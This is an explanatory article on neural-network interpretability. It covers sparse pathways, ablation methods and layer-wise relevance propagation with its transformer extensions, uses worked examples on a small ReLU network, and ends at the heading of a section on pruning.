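# Explaining a neural network's output by its sparse internal pathways and the input features they carry

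## Pathways, ablation and input features

A neural network uses layers of small computing units to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a class label or the next word. Training automatically sets the weights, which are the numbers the units use in their calculations. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit will do, so the output comes with no explanation. One branch of interpretability research tries to explain individual outputs by finding the internal pathway that produced each one and the input features, such as pixels or words, that the pathway carried.

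Explaining an output by a sparse pathway only makes sense if part of the network can matter more than the rest for a given input. For many image networks this is nearly obvious, because a large share of their units output exactly zero on any one picture. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, described such units as creating sparse representations with true zeros, and thought this suited naturally sparse data. For language models it is less obvious. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the subnetwork of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. They found that a small one, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most likely next words). That is encouraging, though such a subnetwork could still miss the rest of the distribution.

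### Neurons, and a network small enough to compute by hand

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies each number coming from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Write a_i for the output of neuron i, and w_ij for the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j. Then

z_j = Σ_i a_i · w_ij + b_j

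a_j = ReLU(z_j) = max(0, z_j)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result, a_j, is the neuron's activation. A convolutional network slides each of its small filters over every part of an image. In these networks, authors often count a whole channel (one filter's outputs at all positions) as a single neuron.

Here, a dead neuron is a ReLU neuron whose activation is zero for the given input, though elsewhere in machine learning "dead" often means zero on every input. The weights leading out of a dead neuron all multiply zero, so it adds nothing to the next layer's sums. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) also treat the zero as informative. They take it to indicate that some feature is missing from the input, just as a positive activation indicates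 that the feature is present.

This example uses a network with three inputs, two hidden layers, one output and no biases, and the input x = (2, 1, 1). The first hidden layer copies the inputs through ReLU. The second has two neurons, k1 and k2, and the output y is their sum.

| Unit | Formula | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(x1) | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | ReLU(x2) | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | ReLU(x3) | 1 | 1 |
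| k1 | ReLU(h1 + h2) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| k2 | ReLU(3·h3 − 2·h1) | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 (dead) |
| y | k1 + k2 | no ReLU here | 3 |

In this forward pass, the ordinary run from input to output, neuron h1 feeds k1 and, through the weight of −2, pushes k2 below zero. Neuron h3 has an activation of 1, but its only connection leads to k2, which is dead for this input, so the activation goes no further. k2 is active in the same network when x = (1, 1, 1), which gives k1 = 2 and k2 = 3 − 2 = 1. The output is again 3, so the output alone doesn't show that the two inputs took different routes.

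### Paths, pathways and circuits

A path is a single chain of neurons from one input to the output, one neuron per layer. The small network has four of them, if only connections with a non-zero weight count:

- x1 → h1 → k1 → y
- x2 → h2 → k1 → y
- x1 → h1 → k2 → y
- x3 → h3 → k2 → y

Four paths are manageable, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, because each added layer multiplies it by the number of neurons in that layer. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) count about 10^28 paths in a network that has 12 layers of 128 neurons each and takes 784-pixel images as input. The network is small by current standards, and they could analyse it on a laptop.

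Researchers therefore more often study the pathway, which Khakzar and colleagues define as a union of paths connecting the input to the output, or equivalently a subnetwork. In the example, h1, h2 and k1 form a pathway that contains two of the four paths. A pathway in this sense is specific to one input, so another photograph, even of the same kind of animal, may have a pathway with different neurons.

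A circuit is also a subnetwork, but researchers select it for a task, usually over many inputs, and normally try to explain what its parts do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. For each of 1,000 prompts from one task, they score the model's components and keep the top few percent as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these per-input circuits, which is half in the main results. A per-input circuit is roughly what Khakzar and colleagues call a pathway.

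Usage varies, though. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* applies the word to subnetworks extracted from a single forward pass, and *Circuit Tracing* draws graphs of a language model's computation on chosen prompts.

The size of the pieces varies too. Li and Subramani's models have between 234 and 1,188 components when they count attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information from one word position to another) and whole blocks of ordinary neurons. When they count neuron by neuron, the total is between 229,376 and 350,208. A claim that "ten percent of the model" matters for a prompt therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of piece was counted.

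### Input attribution

A pathway alone does not show which pixels or words led to the output. A neuron deep in an image network responds to some combination of many pixels, and its position in the network does not reveal which ones. Input attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, these scores can be displayed as a second image, called a saliency map or heatmap. In the example network, an attribution would be three numbers, one each for x1, x2 and x3.

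*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes attribution as assigning credit or blame to the input features. It also points out that a heatmap of these scores is, strictly speaking, not yet an explanation. A person has to interpret it, for example as "the model made this prediction because of that part of the image". This interpretation can be wrong even if the scores are correct by their own definition.

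Methods also differ in how they define a feature's score. It may be a share of the output, where a positive number is evidence for the class and a negative number is evidence against it. Or it may be a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the feature changed slightly. A pixel can have a large share and a small gradient, or the reverse, so the two scores can differ without either being wrong.

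### Four kinds of ablation

Ablation is any intervention that removes a component's normal effect, and it is the natural way to test whether a neuron matters. The next layer still takes a number from the ablated neuron as input, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value.

Zeroing a neuron means setting its activation to zero and running the later layers again to see what the network would output if that neuron were inactive.

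Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. It measures only how much the output depended on the difference between the neuron's activation and that average.

Patching sets a neuron's activation to its value on another, deliberately chosen input. This tests whether the neuron carries the difference between the two inputs.

Freezing a neuron treats its current value as a constant. The output for the current input stays the same, but no gradient passes through the neuron. The gradient with respect to the input then measures how the output would respond to small changes in the input if only the other neurons could react.

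Khakzar and colleagues reasonably use zero to represent a missing feature in ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron often outputs zero, so later layers receive zeros throughout training, and the value plausibly means "feature not found". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), writing mainly about language models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that an activation of zero has no special meaning, which makes the mean a slightly more principled replacement. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attention head's output, unlike a ReLU neuron's, can be positive or negative and has no natural baseline at zero. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that zero can be so unusual a value for a component that it acts as a strong signal itself.

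Zeroing also has a practical drawback. All components of a language model read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream, so an unusual value written by an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was too aggressive for this reason, and that the remaining subnetwork needed more components to keep performing well.

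Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways that replacing an activation can hurt the output. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers compute as if the network had received a different input, or a jumble unlike anything in training.

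To measure how much of the damage was spoofing, meaning harm from the replacement value itself rather than from the lost information, researchers replaced a component's output with the constant that hurt the model least. Any constant removes all of the component's information about the particular input, so any extra harm from zeroing must come from zero being a bad choice of constant. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to predict the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation.

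By that calculation, almost nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing was an artefact of using zero. The figures come from one task in one small language model, so they don't show that zeroing is misleading everywhere. Li and Subramani, who zero components in their main experiments, repeated those experiments with mean ablation and found that their conclusions held. Still, a report of how much removing a neuron changed the output is incomplete without the value that replaced the neuron's activation.

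One weakness of mean ablation is that it can set a neuron to a value the neuron never takes. For example, if a neuron is always either 0 or 10, its average is somewhere in between.

Patching avoids that because the replacement comes from a real run of the network, but the results depend on the choice of second input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates those that process the language. Patching misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if they are necessary for the answer. For example, if one prompt is about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about which country Joe Biden leads, patching will miss the components that establish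 that the answer should be a country.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original run shows what breaks the behaviour, while copying the original activations into the altered run shows what restores it, and neither result implies the other.

Some inputs, such as a photograph of a dog on a beach, have no obvious second input to compare them with. For these cases, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends zeroing, but warns that the resulting activations lie outside what the model normally encounters.

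Freezing a neuron differs from the other interventions because it leaves the output unchanged and removes only the neuron's ability to respond. Khakzar and colleagues isolate a pathway by holding every neuron outside it constant at its current value, so each neuron inside still receives exactly what it received before. Language-model researchers freeze attention patterns for a different purpose. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, this makes the interactions between the model's internal features linear, so that attributing an effect to one of them becomes a clearly defined operation. However, an analysis that holds the attention patterns fixed cannot explain how they arose.

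### Sharing out the output, or selecting a few neurons

Layer-wise relevance propagation and the selection of critical pathways are two different ways of tracing an output back to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe the first in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their method spreads the output value over all the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The share that each neuron or pixel receives is its relevance, which may be negative. The method removes nothing and selects no pathway, so the network stays exactly as it was in the forward pass.

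Earlier researchers looked for critical pathways by pruning a network down to the smallest group of neurons that still gives the same response. Khakzar and colleagues instead score each neuron by its contribution, the effect on the output that they credit to it, and keep only the highest scorers. In most of their experiments, they keep the top 10% in VGG-16 and the top 30% in ResNet-50, both standard image classifiers. Their simplest score estimates how ablating a neuron by setting it to zero would change the output. To make a map of the input, they use a different kind of ablation, freezing the neurons they didn't keep and computing the gradient that still reaches the pixels through the ones they kept.

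The pixel scores therefore mean different things. Bach and colleagues had argued against using the gradient at the input as an explanation because it has no direct relationship to the value of the output there. Khakzar and colleagues use a gradient, but they compute it on a network that they have first altered by freezing. In the example network, the relevances of x1, x2 and x3 must add up to the output, 3, because there are no biases to absorb any relevance, but the entries of a pathway's gradient need not add up to the output.

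## Layer-wise relevance propagation from the output to the input

Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation for classifiers whose score is positive if they detect an object, negative if they don't, and zero if the result is uncertain. The pixel relevances therefore explain how far the score is above or below zero.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) use a photograph of a scooter in an empty street to show how such a share of the score differs from a gradient. The score is very sensitive to the street pixels, because drawing motorbike-like shapes there would raise it. But those pixels contribute little to the photograph's actual score, since they contain nothing scooter-like.

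### Conservation, and why it is not enough

Write R_i for the relevance of neuron i. The output's relevance is the score itself, f(x), and the relevances in every layer below must add up to the same total:

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (inputs)

This is the conservation equation. To satisfy it, each neuron k passes a number, which Bach and colleagues call a message, down to every neuron i that feeds it. Write m_ik for that message. The messages have to meet two conditions:

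R_k = Σ_i m_ik

R_i = Σ_k m_ik

The first line means that neuron k passes down exactly as much relevance as it has. The second means that neuron i's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above. Together they guarantee that relevance is conserved, but they don't determine the size of each message. Bach and colleagues explicitly define the method as a set of constraints that many different procedures satisfy.

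Some of those procedures are useless, as their counterexample shows. Take a linear classifier whose score is a sum of terms c_d, one per feature, and give each feature a share of the score in proportion to the absolute size of its term:

R_d = f(x) · |c_d| / Σ |c_d|

The shares add up to f(x), so the rule conserves relevance, but every feature's relevance has the same sign as the score. If the terms are 5 and −2, the score is 3 and the relevances are about 2.14 and 0.86. The second feature therefore appears as evidence in favour, although it lowered the score by 2. Setting R_d = c_d gives relevances of 5 and −2, which also add up to 3 and show the direction of each feature's effect correctly. (If the classifier has a bias, each feature also gets an equal part of it.) Both rules satisfy the conservation equation, so that equation alone is no reason to prefer the second.

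### Sharing in proportion to activation times weight

The missing ingredient is a rule for the messages. On the forward pass, neuron i adds a_i · w_ik to the sum z_k of neuron k. Bach and colleagues share out k's relevance in the same proportions:

m_ik = R_k · (a_i · w_ik) / z_k

If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's overall sum, its fraction is negative, so its message has the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance. When the neuron's sum and relevance are both positive, an input with a more positive contribution gets at least as large a share of the relevance.

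In the small network with x = (2, 1, 1), the output y = 3 is the sum of k1 = 3 and k2 = 0, so k1 gets a relevance of 3 and k2 gets 0. Neuron k1 received 2 from h1 and 1 from h2, so h1 gets 2 of its relevance and h2 gets 1. Neuron h3 gets 0 because k2 has no relevance to pass back. The hidden relevances are therefore (2, 1, 0), and because each h neuron only copies one input, the input relevances are the same.

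For x = (1, 1, 1), k2 is active. Neuron k1 has a relevance of 2, and k2 has a relevance of 1. Neuron k1 passes 1 each to h1 and h2. Neuron k2 received +3 from h3 and −2 from h1, for a sum of 1, so it passes 3 back to h3 and −2 back to h1. The input relevances are (−1, 1, 3), which again add up to the output, 3.

In the first of these results, where x = (2, 1, 1), x1 gets two thirds of the relevance, yet setting it to zero *raises* the output from 3 to 4. This happens because x1 feeds k1 but also keeps k2 below zero, and without x1, k2 rises to 3. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on, so the method cannot show that x1 is keeping k2 inactive. The relevances correctly describe how the sum of 3 was produced, but they don't predict what happens when an input is removed.

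### When relevance equals gradient times input

Gradient times input is a quicker way to get the same relevances here. It multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with that input. Near x = (2, 1, 1), neuron k2 is inactive and y = x1 + x2, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the products are (2, 1, 0). Near x = (1, 1, 1), y = −x1 + x2 + 3·x3, so the products are (−1, 1, 3).

This is no accident. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrite gradient times input as a rule for passing relevance from one layer to the next:

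R_i = Σ_j (∂a_j/∂a_i) · (a_i / a_j) · R_j

For an active ReLU neuron, the derivative ∂a_j/∂a_i is the weight w_ij, and the activation a_j equals the sum z_j. Substituting these into the expression gives the proportional rule. For an inactive neuron, both methods pass nothing back. So in a network of ReLU neurons and ordinary weighted sums, the plain proportional rule is equivalent to gradient times input.

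Relevance propagation and gradient times input give different results with other activation functions. Relevance propagation divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs according to their contributions to the sum, regardless of the activation function applied afterward. Suppose the output is a single tanh neuron (tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1) with a summed input of 3 and no bias. Its activation is about 0.995, and the proportional rule distributes all of that among the inputs. But the slope of tanh at 3 is only about 0.01, so gradient times input distributes only about 0.03. The neuron is saturated, so a small change in the inputs would barely change the output, even though the inputs are the whole reason the output is high.

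The two also differ when a variant replaces the proportional rule, or when the network contains attention or normalisation layers.

Bach and colleagues also considered explaining the score relative to indecision, using a first-order Taylor approximation. They took the gradient at a nearby image x₀ on which the classifier is exactly undecided, rather than at the image itself, and multiplied it by the difference between the two images. A suitable x₀ can be hard to find, a difficulty relevance propagation avoids because it needs no second image. The closest undecided image may look identical to the original, making their difference uninformative. Moving in a straight line towards an image of another class can produce something that looks like no real photograph.

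### What the epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules repair

The proportional rule divides by z_k, which may be close to zero. With x = (1.49, 1, 1) in the small network, neuron k2 receives 3 from h3 and −2.98 from h1, so its activation is 0.02. It contributes almost nothing to the output, but it passes relevance of 3 back to h3 and −2.98 to h1, each about 150 times its own relevance in magnitude. In a deep network, many nearly cancelling sums like this can fill a heatmap with strong positive and negative specks.

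The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

m_ik = R_k · (a_i · w_ik) / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k))

With ε = 0.02 at k2, both messages shrink by half, while those from a neuron with a sum of 3 would hardly change. However, ε absorbs some relevance at every step, and nearly all of it if ε is very large. Biases also absorb relevance, so a neuron with bias b_k passes down only the fraction 1 − b_k/z_k. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input scores therefore add up exactly to the output only with all biases set to zero. Checking the sum under that condition is a handy way to find programming errors.

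The alpha-beta rule avoids the near-cancellation by dealing with positive and negative contributions separately. Let P_k be the sum of the positive terms that neuron k received and N_k the sum of the negative ones. Then

m_ik = α · R_k · (a_i · w_ik) / P_k if the term is positive

m_ik = β · R_k · (a_i · w_ik) / N_k if the term is negative

with α + β = 1. Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1, so that a neuron with positive relevance hands down twice as much positive relevance as negative. (Samek and colleagues write the same rule with a minus sign, so their β is 1 and the constraint is α − β = 1.) A neuron such as k1, which has no negative inputs, needs the proportional rule instead, because N_k is zero.

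With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. Samek and colleagues trace this version to deep Taylor decomposition, which applies Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time. It reduces the inputs that excite the neuron until it is barely active, and uses that point as the reference. For ReLU networks, this derivation provides the justification that the original rules lacked. Bach and colleagues had left open whether sharing relevance by weighted activation could be derived from anything.

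The gamma rule, a later compromise, replaces each weight w_ik by w_ik + γ · max(0, w_ik) in both the numerator and the denominator. With γ = 0 it is the proportional rule, and as γ grows the negative contributions fade out. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, recommend it for emphasising positive contributions over negative ones. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use it against noise in image models, where the gradients of many stacked layers become erratic. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the epsilon rule there.

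The choice of rule matters a great deal, even in a network with three inputs. For x = (1, 1, 1), changing only the rule at k2 gives:

| Rule at k2 | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the five rows conserve relevance exactly, but they disagree about whether x1 raised or lowered the output, and no row is right about all three inputs. Setting x1 to zero raises the output from 3 to 4, so the proportional rule gives x1 the right sign and the last row gives it the wrong one. Setting x3 to zero lowers the output by only 1, because k2 cannot fall below zero. The last row is therefore right about x3, and the proportional rule's value of 3 is too high.

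Samek and colleagues prefer α = 2 and β = 1 (in their notation) partly because the heatmaps look good and sharp, which is a weak reason to trust them. They add that no single rule suits every model and dataset. Arras and colleagues report a split that also rests on experience, with the epsilon rule used for text and other rules for convolutional layers.

### The original experiments

Two of the four experiments by Bach and colleagues used bag-of-words classifiers instead of neural networks. These classifiers describe an image by how closely its small patches match a fixed vocabulary of typical patches. Relevance propagation also works on them because they compute their score in layers, from patches to vocabulary counts to the score.

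For the synthetic experiment, they trained a classifier on tiles of 102 × 102 pixels, labeled positive if they contained at least one polygon and negative if they contained only circles or nothing. They then moved a window of that size across a larger test picture in steps of 34 pixels and averaged the overlapping heatmaps. Polygons had positive relevance, circles had weakly negative relevance, and empty areas were close to zero. The training labels did not include the polygons' positions within a tile, so the heatmap located the shapes more precisely than the labels did.

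The second set of classifiers had to detect whether an object such as a bus, person, aeroplane or cat was present in photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2009 challenge. In the heatmaps for people, hands and faces below the hairline scored highly. Blue sky appeared to count towards "aeroplane", while the tail of the plane consistently scored negative. The cat classifier responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster with a similar texture and colour. Bach and colleagues drew these conclusions from looking at examples and give no counts.

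Samek and colleagues describe how to measure such reliance on context by dividing the relevance outside the object's bounding box by the relevance inside it. For a neural network on the 2007 edition of the same challenge, context mattered a lot for chairs and sofas, and apparently little for aeroplanes. Although the sky influenced the bag-of-words classifier, it need not influence a different classifier for the same class.

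The neural-network experiments began with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. One network had two hidden layers of 400 tanh neurons and reached 98.25% accuracy. Its training digits were always in the same position, so Bach and colleagues could compare each heatmap with a map of where that digit's ink usually appears. The heatmap for a digit's classifier often highlighted pixels where that digit usually has ink, even if the image showed a different digit.

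Larger networks, with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, were trained on digits shifted by up to four pixels in each direction and with 10% of the pixels corrupted. The best reached 99.2% accuracy. Black pixels had the value 1 and white pixels −1, so blank areas could also carry evidence. For example, the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 was strong evidence for "4" and against "9", because a 9 closes that gap. Heatmaps from ReLU and tanh versions of the network looked similar.

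Bach and colleagues tested the relevance scores beyond visual inspection by flipping pixels between black and white in order of relevance and measuring how the prediction changed. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and much more slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. They also computed heatmaps for a wrong digit and flipped the pixels that counted against it. The network then classified an altered 3 as an 8. A 4 altered toward a 9 became a noisy blob on a vertical line, and its score as a 9 rose only moderately.

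This is decent evidence that the scores rank pixels usefully for this network. But MNIST suits this test, because nearly every pixel is close to black or white and flipping one yields another ordinary pixel value. Bach and colleagues note that a photograph has no equally neutral replacement, because a grey box might mask a flower well but would hide little of a grey road.

Bach and colleagues took a ready-made 15-layer network for the ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and computed heatmaps with ε = 0.01, with ε = 100, and with α = 2 and β = −1. High relevance went to a rooster's comb, the red spots of a black widow spider, and a tabby cat's fur, but also to a patch of similarly coloured road beneath the cat. Setting ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance. They attribute the negative relevance to neurons whose positive and negative inputs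 nearly cancel, but they checked this on only a few images. They also ruled out that the method merely finds edges, because a strongly patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance. Pictures of toilet paper were failures, with weak scores and uninformative heatmaps.

Bach and colleagues give no quantitative measure for any of the ImageNet results, and they acknowledge that it wasn't clear how to judge a heatmap beyond looking at it. Later researchers devised stricter checks, including tests of whether the heatmap changes when the network's weights are randomised.

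### From image classifiers to transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain two operations that the original rules don't cover well. An attention head computes a weighted average of the vectors that represent the words, and the weights depend on those vectors. A normalisation layer divides a vector of activations by a measure of its size.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), one of the earliest uses, propagated relevance only as far as the attention heads, because its purpose was to rank heads rather than words. Ali and colleagues analysed what goes wrong when propagating relevance all the way to the words. They started from gradient times input and checked, for each type of layer, whether the relevance going in equals the relevance coming out.

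Relevance computed as gradient times input nearly vanishes in a normalisation layer. Ali and colleagues show that only the fraction ε/(ε + variance) survives, where ε here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε at one millionth and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the relevance gets through. This happens because doubling all the activations barely changes the normalised result, and gradient times input, summed over the activations, measures the effect of scaling them together.

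Attention causes a different failure because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In the product of 2 and 3, the gradient with respect to the 2 is 3, and the gradient with respect to the 3 is 2. Gradient times input therefore credits each factor with 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the actual product. In a real attention head, the discrepancy depends on how strongly the attention scores and the word vectors vary together.

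One remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. Each attention head then computes an ordinary weighted sum, so the proportional rule applies. The implementation adds one instruction per layer and then computes gradient times input as usual.

The test started with a sentence of blank placeholder tokens and restored the words from most to least relevant, tracking the probability of the correct class. A higher average probability means a better ranking. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, random order scored 0.664, gradient times input scored 0.847, and fixing both attention and the normalisation layers scored 0.908. Almost all of the gain came from the normalisation layers. Fixing those alone scored 0.907, while fixing attention alone scored 0.855. On longer film reviews, fixing attention alone was slightly worse than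 fixing neither (0.911 against 0.920).

Holding attention weights constant leaves their origin unexplained, as in other methods that freeze attention patterns. A head computes these weights by matching a query from one word against keys from the others, but the queries and keys get no relevance when the weights are constant.

Achtibat and colleagues removed that restriction with a method called AttnLRP. Where the head multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor gets half of the relevance, which prevents the double counting. The half that belongs to the weight then passes back through the softmax, the function that turns raw matching scores into weights that add up to one. If s_i is the weight for word i, q_i its matching score, and R_i the relevance of the weight, the matching score receives

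q_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

This rule doesn't fully conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over N zeros still outputs N equal weights of 1/N. Something other than the inputs must produce those weights, and they treat it as a hidden bias. For the normalisation layers, they derive the same rule as Ali and colleagues in a different way.

Their main test removes tokens or image patches twice, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better.

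| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention constant, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention constant, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The new treatment of attention clearly helps for the language model. Propagating through the softmax adds little for the image model, where nearly all the improvement comes from switching to the gamma rule. In a question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7B, a model with extra routing layers, the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% when attention was held constant. AtMan, a method that suppresses tokens one at a time, did better on that model when measured by how well the positive relevance overlapped with the whole answer (0.83 against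 0.72). However, AtMan needs a separate run for every token, while relevance propagation needs only one backward pass for all tokens.

### Competing rules in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers had settled on a common toolkit but still disagreed on some of its rules. Jafari and colleagues treat the normalisation factor as constant, pass relevance unchanged through smooth activation functions, and split it in half at multiplicative gates, where one signal scales another. For attention, they return to treating the weights as constant. They use the resulting coefficients in place of gradients to approximate the results of patching. Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP, like the older version, can run as gradient times input on a suitably modified network, which makes it faster and much simpler to program.

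One objection to the half-and-half rule is that it can explain the same function differently depending on how a program computes it. For the product a · b · c, the rule assigns half the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b if the program multiplies a and b first. If the program multiplies b and c first, a gets half instead. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises this problem for AttnLRP, under the name of implementation invariance. The objection is serious if relevance is supposed to describe the function a network computes, but it matters less if the goal is to describe the particular steps the network took, which is closer to the interest in pathways.

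Other work aims to broaden what LRP covers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls for attributing relevance to the positions of words as well as to the words. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance through the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records, so a new type of layer doesn't need a new hand-written rule.

Applications published in early 2026 mostly took the AttnLRP rules as given. *CRANE* (2026) uses them to score individual neurons in multilingual language models, as a step towards finding neurons specific to one language. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the rules to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples. It uses this average as a stand-in for the average squared gradient, which measures sensitivity, although Bach and colleagues introduced relevance as an alternative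 to sensitivity.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

An ordinary relevance map combines everything the network used. But layer-wise relevance propagation also assigns relevance to every hidden neuron on its way back to the pixels, so a researcher can pass on the relevance of some neurons and block the rest. *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through concept relevance propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on this filtering. Its "concepts" are hidden channels, some of which respond to something recognisable, such as fur or an eye.

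The procedure adds one step to the usual backward pass. When the pass reaches the layer that contains a chosen set of channels, the relevance of all other channels in that layer is set to zero. The pass then continues to the input with the usual rules. The result is an input map for the chosen channels alone, and if no relevance leaks along the way, the map's values sum to the relevance that those channels had.

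For x = (1, 1, 1) in the small network, the full map was (−1, 1, 3). Letting relevance through only k1 gives (1, 1, 0), which adds up to k1's relevance of 2. Letting it through only k2 gives (−2, 0, 3), which adds up to k2's relevance of 1. The two maps sum to the full one because each message is a fixed fraction of the relevance above it. They also show that x1's −1 is the sum of +1 through k1 and −2 through k2, which can't be seen from the full map alone.

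A researcher can filter at several layers in one pass. Choosing k2 and then h3 leaves a single path, from x3 through h3 and k2 to the output, with a relevance of 3. Choosing a whole pathway works the same way, so this method can directly turn a subnetwork into an input map. With the proportional rule and ReLU neurons, it also gives the same result as freezing. Freezing k1 at its current value leaves the gradient (−2, 0, 3), and multiplying this by the input (1, 1, 1) gives the map for k2.

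Filtering relevance doesn't change the forward pass, so the map doesn't show what the network would do with only those channels. The map for a dead channel is also all zeros, even if an input's effect on that channel changes the output. With x = (2, 1, 1), k2 is dead, but x1's effect on it determines whether the output is 3 or 4.

*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) applies a related idea to language models, using a mask to highlight the relevance from attention heads it identifies as important.

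In their AttnLRP work, Achtibat and colleagues used hidden relevance to find individual neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicts "Arctic", and neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among those with high relevance for that word. They collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated this neuron most, then propagated relevance back from the neuron instead of the output to find which words had activated it. The words were about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

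The demonstration is better evidence about the sweets neuron than about the cold one, because it changed both at once. Strongly amplifying the sweets neuron might have overridden "Arctic" even with neuron 3948 left on.

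## Finding a pathway by pruning for one input

Pruning finds a pathway by removing neurons for as long as the network's response to the input stays the same. The neurons that remain are the pathway. Layer-wise relevance propagation, by contrast, keeps the network intact and divides up its output. Pruning was in use before it was applied to explaining predictions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) cites a 1988 paper by Mozer and Smolensky as an early example of finding a network's relevant units and removing the rest. Pruning for one input can remove far more neurons than ordinary pruning, because the remaining network only has to work on that input.

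### The pruning objective

Each neuron gets a mask value, which is 1 if the neuron stays and 0 if pruning sets its activation to zero. Write m for the list of mask values and a for the list of activations. Khakzar and colleagues state the objective as

minimise L( f(x), f(x; m ⊙ a) ) over all masks m with ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Here f(x) is the full network's output, and f(x; m ⊙ a) is the output when each activation is multiplied by its mask value. L measures the difference between the two outputs, ‖m‖₀ is the number of neurons kept, and κ is the most that can be kept. The smallest κ for which the two outputs are equal or nearly equal gives the smallest set of neurons that preserves the response.

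The formula compares outputs and nothing else. Zeroing some neurons can change the activations of those that stay, and the objective doesn't penalise that.

A network with N neurons has 2^N possible masks, which is too many to try unless the network is very small. Practical methods therefore search for a good mask without a guarantee of finding the best one.

### Distillation guided routing

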